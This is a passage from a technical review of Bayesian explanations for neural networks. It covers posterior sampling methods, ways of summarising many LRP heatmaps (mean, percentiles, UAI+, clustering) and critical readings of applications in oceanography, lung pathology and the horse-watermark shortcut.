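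*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran HMC on modern image networks using 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A single sample took tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so the result serves as a reference for methods that need less computation. Even this reference may not cover the whole posterior. Sharma and colleagues found that separate HMC runs agreed on about 90% of CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% of images in some altered versions of the dataset. Runs that had all covered the same posterior should agree more closely.

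Newer samplers compute gradients on small batches of data and start from networks that are already trained. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) run several such chains from different starting points to cover several modes. On CIFAR-10, their sampler reached 91.4% accuracy with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million weights, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. An older small-batch sampler did just as well on CIFAR-10. On another dataset, with a vision transformer of 22 million weights, the new sampler reached 77.3% and the ensemble 76.9%. Both networks are much larger than HMC can normally handle, but VGG-16 is six times as large as the vision transformer. Small batches also introduce a bias that the method reduces but does not remove.

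A deep ensemble is a simpler approach in which networks are trained separately from different random starts and usually end up in different modes. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Ensemble members are not strictly posterior samples, but the 2021 HMC study found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were.

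The drawback is that training an ensemble takes a lot of compute. Most ensembles have about five members, which is too few to estimate a 5th percentile. Bykov and colleagues trained 100 networks for their 2021 comparison, but these were small LeNet networks for handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. With a larger network, one could train five members and draw 20 dropout masks for each. This would give 100 heatmaps, but from only five independently trained solutions.

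Ensembles that need less compute share most of their weights, which can make their members too similar to be a useful sample. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent work showing that the members of one such method, BatchEnsemble, compute nearly identical functions. Their heatmaps would probably be nearly identical for the same reason. Other methods estimate uncertainty with a formula in a single pass and do not produce different networks, so the loop has nothing to sample unless the method also provides a distribution over weights.

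### How many heatmaps to draw

Computation grows linearly with the number of samples. Lee and Millan Arias measured a speed of 29 heatmaps per second for an LRP library on VGG-16. At that speed, 100 heatmaps take about three and a half seconds. With MC dropout on the pretrained VGG-16, the program can run the convolutional layers forward once and reuse the activations, but it has to repeat the backward pass for every mask.

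In 2020, Bykov and colleagues drew 100 samples per photograph and found this sufficient for a rough picture of the uncertainty. That many is usually enough to estimate averages, because with independent samples the standard error of a pixel's mean relevance is a tenth of the standard deviation across heatmaps.

Percentiles in the tails are less certain. With 100 samples, a pixel's 5th percentile depends on about five heatmaps, and its 1st percentile on about one. The share of heatmaps below the true 5th percentile varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so the estimate may be closer to the 3rd or 7th percentile. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

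Chance matters more when a photograph has 50,176 pixels. Suppose a pixel's relevance is negative in 10% of all networks in the posterior. It still has a 2.4% chance of being negative in fewer than five of 100 heatmaps, which would make it look reliably positive. If 10,000 pixels were like this, about 240 would look reliably positive by chance.

More samples reduce only this sampling error. A million dropout masks would approximate the dropout distribution almost perfectly, but the convolutional weights would still be fixed and the samples would all come from one mode. Successive samples from a single HMC chain are also correlated, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent ones.

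### Monte Carlo Relevance Propagation

Fischer and Schneider (2020) proposed Monte Carlo Relevance Propagation (MCRP) in *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty* in August 2020, two months after Bykov and colleagues' first paper. Older references and the project page, *monte carlo relevance propagation* (Fabi, 2020), list the paper under Fabi and Schneider. MCRP is the sampling loop with MC dropout and the $z^+$-rule, using the same dropout mask in the forward and backward passes.

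Fischer and Schneider applied it to a pretrained VGG-16 with a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 samples per image. They averaged each pixel's relevance over the three colour channels and then rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{R}_t \leftarrow \frac{\hat{R}_t - \min(\hat{R}_t)}{\max(\hat{R}_t) - \min(\hat{R}_t)}.$$

They computed each pixel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the rescaled heatmaps, using $\sigma$ as the uncertainty score. They also computed the signal-to-noise ratio $\mu / \sigma$, which is high for pixels that are consistently relevant, and the product $\mu \cdot \sigma$, which they call confusion. Confusion is high for pixels that are relevant on average but vary a lot.

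In pictures of cats, dogs, birds and spiders, the mean relevance was highest on the head or face, while uncertainty was high on the legs, bodies and plumage. Fischer and Schneider suggest that this uncertainty arises because related animals share these features. The explanation is plausible, but they show only example images and do not test it, for instance by comparing shared and distinctive body parts across many photographs.

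The rescaling could also produce part of this pattern. Suppose two heatmaps give three pixels the relevances 4, 2, 0 and 8, 2, 0. After rescaling, they become 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, 0.25, 0. The first pixel's uncertainty score is zero even though its relevance doubled, while the second pixel has a score of 0.125 even though its relevance did not change. A pixel that is always the most relevant, perhaps on an animal's face, will always have an uncertainty score of zero, however much its original relevance varies.

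Dropout acts only near the output of this network, and the convergence of the $z^+$-rule may also hide the resulting differences between samples. Fischer and Schneider acknowledge that the results depend on the propagation rule, the training procedure and the architecture. This weakens their proposal to prefer networks with less total relevance uncertainty in safety-critical uses, since a lower dropout rate could also reduce the total.

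## Summarising many heatmaps in one

Sampling a posterior can produce 100 heatmaps of one photograph. Nobody can compare that many by eye, so users combine them into one or a few images, and every way of combining them loses something. Four heatmaps with two features are enough to show what. Suppose that four sampled networks explain the same input:

| | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
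|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Network 2 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Network 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Network 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum of each feature | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Maximum of each feature | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Each network conserves relevance, so the sums in the first four rows equal the networks' outputs. Network 1 has the LRP-0 scores of the two-input network at $(1, 2)$.

The scores in the mean heatmap add up to 3, which is the mean output. With only four networks, the minimum and maximum score of each input replace a low and a high percentile. The minimum heatmap adds up to −2 and the maximum heatmap to 8, although every output lies between 2 and 4. No network has either heatmap. The minimum heatmap combines the $x_1$ score of network 1 with the $x_2$ score of network 4.

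The mean hides the disagreement about $x_1$, which strongly opposes the output in network 1 and supports it in network 4. A second heatmap can show this with standard deviations, which are 2.24 for $x_1$ and 1.58 for $x_2$. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) combine the two heatmaps by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This coefficient of variation is −2.24 for $x_1$ and 0.40 for $x_2$, so the score of $x_1$ is much less certain relative to its size. But the ratio becomes very large in magnitude when the mean is near zero, so even an unimportant background pixel can get an enormous value. If network 4 gave $x_1$ a relevance of 6 instead of 2, the mean would be zero and the ratio undefined.

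The median equals the mean in this example, but it doesn't conserve relevance in general. If three networks all output 3, and each assigns all 3 to a different one of three features, the median relevance of every feature is zero.

### When the mean heatmap explains the mean output

A mean heatmap with the right total could still differ from the heatmap of the averaged function. In 2021, Bykov and colleagues proved that the two are the same for some attribution methods. Write $\mathcal{T}_x$ for the operation that turns a function into a heatmap at the input $x$. Then

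$$\mathcal{T}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_W f_W\big] = \mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathcal{T}_x f_W\big],$$

provided that $\mathcal{T}_x$ is linear and does not depend on the weights except through the function $f_W$. The gradient meets both conditions, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So does integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a fixed path, and so does LRP-0 in a ReLU network, where it equals gradient times input.

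The proof has to deal with inputs at which a ReLU is just switching, because the gradient does not exist there. For any one network, these inputs have zero volume in the input space. So for almost every input, the networks with a ReLU switching exactly there together have zero posterior probability and do not affect the average.

The theorem saves memory because it lets a program explain one network at a time and keep a running average of the heatmaps. Explaining the averaged function directly would mean holding every sampled network and its record of computations in memory at once. For 100 separately trained copies of VGG-16, the weights alone would take about 55 GB.

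The averaged function differs from the network with averaged weights. If $f_W(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ and $W$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the mean output at $x = 1$ is 0.5, but the mean weight is 0, so the network with averaged weights outputs 0. Bykov and colleagues use the network with averaged weights as their baseline, so their baseline heatmap and their mean heatmap explain different functions.

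### Rules that the theorem does not cover

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, as in the chain rule for gradients, in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. With the gamma and alpha-beta rules, these matrices contain the layer's weights and activations, so the operation that produces the heatmap changes from one sampled network to the next, which violates a condition of the theorem. The epsilon rule has the same problem, because its effect depends on the size of the sums inside each network.

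The hidden neurons of the two-input network provide an example. Let one network compute $2h_1$ and another $-4h_2$. Their average is $h_1 - 2h_2$, the function of the original network. At $(1, 2)$, the heatmaps are:

| Rule | Mean of the two heatmaps | Heatmap of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−4, 6) | (−4, 6) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (−0.98, 3.02) | (−0.93, 2.40) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (−1, 3) | (0.33, 1.67) |

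With the gamma rule, even the sign of $x_1$ differs. A composite that uses the gamma or alpha-beta rule in some layers can fail in the same way. The epsilon rule is safe in practice when ε is negligible, and Bykov and colleagues used $10^{-9}$ in their 2020 experiments. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, but their paper wrongly attributes this property to the gamma rule.

For these rules, the mean heatmap is still the exact heatmap of a combined network, in which one extra neuron averages the outputs of the sampled networks and uses LRP-0. Each of the $M$ networks then receives its own output divided by $M$ as relevance, and the resulting input scores add up to the mean heatmap. This holds for any rule used inside the sampled networks, but a different network that computes the same average may have a different heatmap.

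Another gap is that the theorem covers the average of whatever output the heatmaps explain, usually a logit, whereas a Bayesian classifier averages probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the logit of A minus the logit of B is 5, −2 and −2 in three networks. The mean difference is 0.33, which favours A. The probabilities of A are 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.41, so the Bayesian prediction is B. The mean heatmap of the logit difference would therefore explain a preference for A, although the classifier predicts B.

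One can instead average the gradients of the probabilities, which the theorem does cover. This weights each network's logit gradient by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.007, 0.105 and 0.105 here. The most confident network gets the least weight because its probability hardly responds to small changes in its logit.

How quickly a mean heatmap settles also depends on the rule. Binder and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ heatmaps. They average over altered copies of an image rather than over networks, but the proof applies to any independent scores within fixed bounds. In one test, they added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each photograph, compared two separate averages of 100 ResNet-50 heatmaps. Once the scales were equalised, the two averages were typically 3.1 times as far apart for squared gradients as for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1. However,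 that rule also gives almost the same heatmap for different classes.

### Intersection and union heatmaps

In 2020, Bykov and colleagues proposed replacing the mean with a percentile and called the method Bayesian LRP:

$$\text{B-LRP}_\alpha(x) = \mathcal{P}_\alpha\big(\{R_1, \ldots, R_M\}\big).$$

$\mathcal{P}_\alpha$ takes the α-th percentile of the sampled scores separately for each feature. This α is unrelated to the alpha-beta rule. In the 2021 paper, the 5th percentile gives the intersection heatmap and the 95th percentile gives the union heatmap.

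A pixel has positive relevance in about 95% of the sampled networks if its 5th percentile is positive, and negative relevance in about 95% if its 95th percentile is negative. When the two percentiles have opposite signs, the pixel supports the output in some networks and counts against it in others. In the four-network example, $x_2$ ranges from 2 to 6, so it is positive in every network, while $x_1$ ranges from −4 to 2. The intersection heatmap alone would not show that the sign of $x_1$ varies, because its minimum would also be −4 if every network gave it −4.

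Bykov and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a castle, using a pretrained VGG-16, MC dropout and a composite of LRP rules. The standard heatmap is positive on the castle but also on a lamppost and a car. The castle stays positive at the 5th percentile, while the lamppost turns negative and becomes positive again at the 95th.

The percentile is computed for each pixel separately, so an intersection heatmap does not necessarily show a set of features that nearly all networks use together, as its name suggests. For example, if 25 pixels each have negative relevance in a different four of 100 networks, all 25 are positive in the intersection heatmap, even though each network uses one of them as evidence against the class. Likewise, a union heatmap can combine features that no single network uses together.

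Percentiles need more memory than a mean, because the program has to keep every heatmap until the end. Sorting each pixel's scores adds little computation. In the September 2025 journal version of their 2021 paper, Bykov and colleagues give the total computation as $N$ attributions plus sorting time proportional to $dN \log N$, for $N$ networks and $d$ features.

### The share of networks that agree

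Another summary, UAI+ (short for "union and intersection"), shows how often a feature has clearly positive relevance. Bykov and colleagues divide all positive scores by the largest score in any of the sampled heatmaps, then apply a threshold of 0.05, roughly where positive relevance becomes visible in their images.

In the four-network example, the largest score is 6, so the threshold corresponds to a relevance of 0.3. Only one network gives $x_1$ a relevance above this, while all four do for $x_2$, so the UAI+ scores are 25% and 100% respectively.

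Both versions of the paper define UAI+ the other way round, as the probability that the relevance is *below* the threshold, which would give 75% and 0%. The figures fit the share above the threshold, because red marks high values and the areas described as important. Comparing implementations therefore requires checking which definition the code uses.

Dividing by one common maximum preserves changes in the strongest pixel, which Fischer and Schneider's method hides by rescaling each heatmap separately. But it also means a single extreme score can affect every feature. If the 6 in network 1 were 60, the threshold would rise to 3, and the UAI+ score of $x_2$ would drop from 100% to 50%.

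### Grouping heatmaps into strategies

Averages and percentiles both blur together networks that reach the same output in different ways. Clustering keeps them apart by sorting similar heatmaps into groups and averaging within each group. Bykov and colleagues use SpRAy, an existing method for comparing heatmaps of many different images, and apply it to many heatmaps of one image:

1. Rescale the heatmaps and shrink them by averaging neighbouring pixels.
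2. Link each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours, which gives a matrix $M$ with 1 for linked pairs and 0 for the rest.
3. Compute $L = D - M$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each heatmap.
4. Count the eigenvalues of $L$ that are zero or close to zero. This suggests the number of clusters.
5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to the eigenvectors.

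Without rescaling and with $k = 1$, the heatmaps of networks 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, as are those of networks 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two clusters, with means of (−3, 5.5) and (1, 2.5). These represent two strategies, with $x_1$ having negative relevance in the first and slightly positive relevance in the second. The entries of the cluster means sum to 2.5 and 3.5, the mean outputs of the two pairs, so clustering preserves conservation as long as one averages the original heatmaps. With $k = 2$, all four heatmaps are connected, so only one eigenvalue is zero and the two strategies merge into one cluster.

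Bykov and colleagues demonstrated the method on one picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. They drew heatmaps from a small network with MC dropout and found seven clusters. These heatmaps showed absolute gradients instead of LRP scores, so the clusters cannot show whether the sign of a pixel's contribution differs between networks.

In 2021, Bykov and colleagues interpreted the seven clusters as the main modes of the Bayesian network. In the 2025 version, they drop this assumption and call the clusters an exploratory view of the possible diversity. The more cautious interpretation is right, because MC dropout produces variations of a single trained solution. The share of heatmaps in a cluster, which they interpret as the strength of a strategy, also depends on the dropout rate the user chose.

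### Removing pixels in percentile order

The 2020 paper tested the percentiles with pixel-flipping. Bykov and colleagues treated each percentile heatmap as an ordinary heatmap and replaced the pixels with random values. They used the epsilon rule and MC dropout for both datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | Small convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy |
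| ImageNet (photographs) | 300 from ten classes | Pretrained VGG-16 |

On MNIST, the 5th and 25th percentiles beat standard LRP, especially over the first 12% of pixels (about 120 per image). On ImageNet, the 5th percentile also found the most relevant pixels more accurately, but standard LRP was better at finding moderately relevant ones. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

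On MNIST, the median performed about as well as standard LRP, even though, like the low percentiles, it uses all the sampled networks. The gain from the low percentiles therefore seems to come from ranking pixels with variable relevance lower, and not simply from combining many heatmaps. Bykov and colleagues suggest that standard LRP is noisy enough to rank some less relevant pixels above the most relevant ones.

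### Digits on photographic backgrounds

In the 2021 paper, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs. The background carries no information about the digit, so a good network should rely on the digit alone. They measured how well the heatmaps located the digit using AUC, which scores the ranking of all pixels, and mass accuracy, which is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit.

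They tested 10,000 images with 100 heatmaps per image, again using the epsilon rule. The networks came from an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, a Laplace approximation or MC dropout. Each pair of numbers gives the AUC and then the mass accuracy:

| Heatmap | Ensemble | Laplace | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.501 / 0.251 | 0.499 / 0.250 |
| Baseline (mean weights) | none | 0.535 / 0.846 | 0.535 / 0.918 |
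| Mean | 0.497 / 0.936 | 0.503 / 0.851 | 0.512 / 0.914 |
| Intersection | 0.156 / 1.000 | 0.149 / 0.783 | 0.170 / 0.988 |
| Union | 0.877 / 0.774 | 0.863 / 0.700 | 0.858 / 0.870 |
| UAI+ | 0.786 / 0.898 | 0.783 / 0.794 | 0.714 / 0.937 |

The ensemble has no baseline because averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not produce a meaningful network.

The union heatmap has the highest AUC in all three cases. Bykov and colleagues also conclude that the intersection heatmap is by far the best for mass accuracy. That is true of the ensemble and MC dropout, but with the Laplace approximation it scores 0.783, below the baseline's 0.846.

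The standard deviation of 0.407 helps explain this exception. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.783 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.412, so nearly all the individual scores must be close to 0 or 1. The figures would fit a score of about 0.99 for 79% of the images and 0 for the other 21%. The 5th percentile probably left no positive pixels in about a fifth of the images, and the program scored these empty heatmaps as zero. If so, the intersection heatmap rarely pointed to the wrong place but often gave no explanation.

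UAI+ beats the baseline on both measures only with MC dropout. With the Laplace approximation, it has a higher AUC but a lower mass accuracy.

In the 2025 version, Bykov and colleagues say they rely on locating objects because faithfulness tests such as pixel-flipping assume a single explanation per prediction and are hard to apply to a distribution of explanations. But the 2020 paper had already applied pixel-flipping to one percentile at a time, which would have worked here too. Without such a test, the table shows where the relevance lies, but not whether the percentiles rank pixels by their effect on the output.

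In *Bayes-PD*, Amiaud-Plachy, Bent and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach and the same two measures to proteins. They trained a Bayesian network to predict how strongly antibody-like proteins bind to a target, sampled networks from it and explained each one with integrated gradients, a method that the averaging theorem covers. In place of a digit, they used the regions of the protein that normally touch the target. Much, but not all, of the attribution fell on these regions. They suggest trusting a prediction more if its uncertainty is low and its explanation is biologically plausible. The support for this advice is limited, because their test set had only 126 proteins, split into three groups. A protein's binding regions are also a less certain reference than a pasted digit, because other parts of the protein can affect binding.

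### Why a low percentile wins one test and a high one another

The 5th percentile did well in pixel-flipping but had the worst AUC, lower than even a random heatmap's. A made-up image with 10 digit pixels and 30 background pixels shows how both can happen. Suppose the background pixels always have relevance close to zero, while the digit pixels have large relevance that varies between networks.

| Pixels | Intersection score | Union score |
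|---|---|---|
| 2 digit pixels, reliably positive | 1 | 3 |
| 8 digit pixels, uncertain sign | −3 | 3 |
| 30 background pixels | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The intersection heatmap ranks two of the ten digit pixels above the background and the other eight below it, so its AUC is 0.2. Its mass accuracy is 1 because only digit pixels have positive scores. The union heatmap ranks all ten digit pixels above the background, so its AUC is 1. But its 30 small background scores add up to 9, while the digit's scores add up to 30, so its mass accuracy is 30/39, or 0.77. These values resemble the ensemble's results.

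Pixel-flipping depends most on the top of the ranking, at least over the first pixels. The intersection heatmap starts with two reliable pixels, but the next 30 steps flip background pixels. This would match the 2020 finding that low percentiles do better early on but are worse at finding moderately relevant pixels. The two experiments used different images, so the link between them is an inference.

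The choice of percentile thus depends on whether the user would rather miss some relevant pixels or inspect some irrelevant ones. A low percentile highlights only a few pixels that are very likely to matter, while a high percentile includes more irrelevant pixels but is less likely to miss a relevant one.

### Does the spread locate the digit?

The AUCs of the intersection and union heatmaps are almost mirror images around 0.5. They add up to 1.03 for the ensemble, 1.01 for the Laplace approximation and 1.03 for MC dropout. If a pixel's scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

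$$\text{5th percentile} \approx \mu - 1.64\,\sigma, \qquad \text{95th percentile} \approx \mu + 1.64\,\sigma.$$

When $\sigma$ differs much more between pixels than $\mu$ does, the union heatmap ranks pixels by their spread, and the intersection heatmap ranks them in the opposite order. Their AUCs must then add up to about 1, as they do here. The mean heatmaps have AUCs of about 0.5, so the average signed relevance hardly separates the digit from the background. This suggests that the spread of relevance locates the digit better than its sign does.

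The mean heatmap's high mass accuracy fits this reading. In the ensemble, 94% of the heatmap's positive relevance lies on the digit, but its AUC is no better than chance. Both can be true if the digit contains strongly positive and strongly negative pixels and the background stays near zero, because the positive digit pixels then rank above the background and the negative ones below it.

A large spread does not prove that the network uses a pixel. With a negligible ε, relevance is essentially gradient times input, so its standard deviation is the pixel's absolute value times the standard deviation of the gradient. Doubling a pixel's value therefore doubles the spread, even if the gradient varies no more across networks. If the digits are brighter than the photographs behind them, brightness alone could raise the union heatmap's AUC. *Feature salience* (2026), which examines LRP among other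 methods, argues more generally that explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

Calculating the AUC for heatmaps of the standard deviation, the pixel brightness, and the absolute relevance from a single network would help to settle this. If the standard deviation scored about as well as the union heatmap and the other two scored much worse, the spread would contain information that one network cannot provide. If the absolute relevance from a single network also reached about 0.87, locating the digit would not require sampling 100 networks.

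## Using Bayesian heatmaps in ocean science, pathology and photo classification

For the digits pasted onto photographs, the correct explanation was known because only the digit could matter. Applied work has weaker checks. Oceanographers can compare relevance with the equations of ocean circulation, pathologists can compare it with cells they have marked by hand, and anyone can see when relevance in a horse photo falls on a watermark instead of the horse.

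### Sorting the Atlantic into regimes

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise which physical processes dominate the circulation at each point of the ocean. Earlier work had sorted the points of a numerical ocean model into six regimes, A to F, by clustering the terms of the governing equations. The network predicts the regime from eight inputs: the curl of the wind stress (the twisting force of the wind on the water), the Coriolis effect, the depth, the sea level, and the slopes of both depth and sea level in two directions. Because the regimes come from equations, physicists know roughly which inputs should matter for each.

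The network has four small hidden layers, and variational inference gives every weight a normal distribution. Clare and colleagues tested it on the Atlantic after training it on the other oceans, and it identified 80% of the points correctly. This was about as well as an ordinary network with the same layers had done.

Prediction entropy was mostly low where the network was correct and higher where it was wrong. Near Greenland, for example, the network often predicted the wrong regime but assigned the correct one almost as much probability. Off the north coast of South America, however, it assigned nearly all the probability to a wrong regime. The entropy there was almost zero, so low entropy alone is not a reason to trust a prediction. Clare and colleagues did not test whether the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output separates right from wrong predictions equally well.

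### Where the sampled networks disagree about the inputs

To explain the predictions, Clare and colleagues sampled networks from the posterior and applied the epsilon rule to each. They then mapped the inputs whose relevance had the same sign at the 25th and 75th percentiles. This criterion guarantees agreement on the sign among only about three quarters of the networks, whereas the intersection heatmap requires 95%. Clare and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as consistent across the whole ensemble.

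| Place | Input | Relevance | Physical expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-driven gyre | Wind stress curl | Strongly positive | Main driver |
| Wind-driven gyre | Coriolis effect | Strongly negative | Should have some influence |
| Gulf Stream leaving the coast | Wind stress curl, Coriolis effect | Strongly positive | Main drivers |
| Gulf Stream leaving the coast | East–west slope of the sea level | Changes sign between the percentiles | None given |

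The most informative case is the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, an underwater mountain range. The network predicted the correct regime there with high certainty, yet the relevance of almost every input was more uncertain than in the surrounding water. In regime F, the relevance of the north–south slope of the sea level also changed sign between the percentiles, although the predictions had low entropy. A single network would have given each of these inputs only one score, but the samples showed that networks can predict the same regime while assigning different relevance to the inputs.

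Only the depth had a reliable relevance score at the ridge, and that score was strongly negative. Clare and colleagues call inputs with negative relevance "actively unhelpful" and suggest that predictions at the ridge should depend more on the slope of the sea level than on the depth. LRP alone doesn't support this, because an input with negative relevance can correctly count as evidence against a regime. Retraining the network without the depth would show whether its predictions improve.

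The relevance scores also form coherent patterns on the map. Neighbouring points have similar winds and sea levels, so many networks would produce such patterns, though Clare and colleagues find them striking because the network processes each point separately. The agreement with theory about the gyre and the Gulf Stream is better evidence that the network learned some real physics. Clare and colleagues recommend using the unexpected scores only to suggest hypotheses for physical studies.

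### Comparing LRP with SHAP

Eight inputs give only 256 combinations of present and absent features, so Clare and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values for the sampled networks. They compared the general trends of LRP and SHAP for seven groups of inputs in each of the six regimes. Of the 42 comparisons, 25 match and 6 have opposite signs. In regime F, for example, the wind stress curl has medium negative relevance in LRP but a strongly positive SHAP value, and the SHAP value fits the theory better.

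Clare and colleagues conclude that LRP and SHAP generally agree and that their differences come from how the methods work or from uncertain predictions. Uncertainty cannot explain all the differences. In regime B, the two methods give the depth scores of opposite sign even though the predictions mostly have low entropy. In regime C, LRP gives the sea level almost no relevance and SHAP gives it a strongly positive score, both with high certainty.

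The results may differ partly because the two methods measured different things. Each SHAP value concerns the probability of one regime, relative to an average prediction, whereas Clare and colleagues describe their LRP scores as covering all regimes at once. Using both methods to explain the same regime's score would allow a closer comparison.

The SHAP values also varied less across the samples. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the weights are more uncertain than the predictions. Another possible reason is that LRP, unlike SHAP, can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the study reports variance only as low, medium or high and rescales the LRP scores.

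### Locating cancer cells in lung tissue

In 2021, Bykov and colleagues tested whether Bayesian heatmaps can locate cancer cells in microscope images. They used 22,302 small image patches, annotated by pathologists, from 200 lung cancer cases in a Berlin hospital's archive. A VGG-16 network trained on 17,884 of these patches classified the test patches as cancer or non-cancer with an accuracy of 86.96%. Since 69.9% of the training patches show no cancer, always answering "non-cancer" would probably have been right about 70% of the time. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms, was 0.82.

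For patches that did contain cancer, they measured how well each heatmap ranked the marked cancer cells above the rest of the image:

| Heatmap | Localisation AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline (mean weights) | 0.653 |
| Mean | 0.664 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| Median | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

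The AUC rises steadily with the percentile. The median raises it 0.028 above the baseline, so over 40% of the total gain of 0.067 does not require a high percentile. Even the best result is modest, since a random cancer pixel outranks a random non-cancer pixel only 72% of the time.

The standard deviations are all close to 0.17, more than twice the gain, but they measure how much the AUC varies between patches, not the uncertainty in the averages. If 30% of the 4,418 test patches show cancer, as in the training data, each average comes from about 1,300 patches and has a standard error of roughly 0.005. The average improvement is then unlikely to be due to chance, although patches from the same patient are not fully independent. For a single patch, the AUC depends more on how well the network locates the cancer than on the choice of percentile.

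The result also differs from the one for pasted digits, where the AUCs of the 5th and 95th percentiles added up to about 1 and the mean heatmap did no better than chance. Here the two AUCs add up to 1.33, so the average relevance helps to locate the cancer cells, and the spread adds some information.

Anyone repeating the experiment will have to decide where to put the extra dropout. It goes after the first and third pooling layers according to the paper's main text, but after every pooling layer according to its appendix.

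### Screening for cancer and confirming a diagnosis

Bykov and colleagues recommend high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the worst error, and low percentiles for pointing a pathologist to the most certain regions. Suppose 20 of the 100 cells in a sample are cancerous. A high-percentile heatmap might highlight 40 cells, including 19 of the cancerous ones but also 21 healthy ones. A low-percentile heatmap might highlight only 6 cells, all cancerous. This would help confirm that cancer is present, but a pathologist couldn't assume the other 94 cells were healthy, because 14 of them are cancerous.

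The experiment does not establish that the percentiles work this way in practice. The AUC measures the whole ranking, not how many cancer cells a heatmap misses at an acceptable number of false alarms. The experiment also left out healthy patches, so it does not show how often a high percentile would highlight harmless tissue, a central problem in screening. Bykov and colleagues expect faster diagnoses and fewer missed tumours, but they did not test the heatmaps with pathologists.

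Bykov and colleagues write that low-percentile heatmaps can identify the tissue most likely to be cancer. This claim needs more caution than the paper gives it, because the sampled networks may all be wrong about the same region.

Researchers can also adjust a single network to find more cancer or raise fewer false alarms. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) changed the share of cancer patches in each training batch from 50% to 80%. The new network found more of the cancer cells, and its LRP heatmaps became almost entirely positive. Percentiles allow a similar adjustment after training, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same tissue.

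Hägele and colleagues also checked their heatmaps against thousands of individual cells marked by a pathologist. In skin cancer, the network gave small positive relevance to immune cells that had entered the tumour. Excluding the two images that contained these cells raised the AUC to 0.94. This increase shows that an average score can hide a specific, correctable mistake, although the 0.94 is not comparable with the 0.72 above because Hägele and colleagues averaged the relevance around each cell.

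### What a pathology study should report

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They ask researchers who use LRP to report the propagation rules and test faithfulness. They also recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing where the two disagree, because LRP alone cannot show that a region influences the prediction. A region may score highly because it appears alongside the feature that influences the prediction.

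Innani and colleagues recommend testing a region's influence on the model's output by blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue, rather than blacking it out. They treat whether an explanation makes sense to a pathologist as a separate question. The lung experiment addresses only this question, by comparing relevance with marked cells. It also uses tissue from a single hospital, whereas Innani and colleagues want explanations checked across hospitals, scanners and stains.

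Their review does not cover formal uncertainty estimates, so it gives no guidance on Bayesian heatmaps. A study that uses these heatmaps should also report the method for sampling networks, the dropout rate or equivalent setting, the number of samples and the percentiles, since the heatmaps depend on all of these.

How much explanation a clinical tool needs is disputed. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts who considered good performance on new patients essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only advisable. Innani and colleagues themselves take a middle position and ask for stronger evidence in high-risk uses.

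### The watermark on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's behaviour. Researchers use the name for networks that give correct answers for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues described a well-known case in 2016 and 2019. Photographs of horses in the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset often contained a watermark, which classifiers learned to use as evidence for "horse".

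Bykov and colleagues returned to this case with a VGG-16 that reached 91.6% accuracy on the dataset. They show heatmaps of two horse photographs and report that the watermark remains highly relevant at the 5th percentile in both. However, the caption names the rider as the shortcut in the second photograph instead of the watermark. The heatmaps therefore provide one clear example of the watermark shortcut and perhaps a second.

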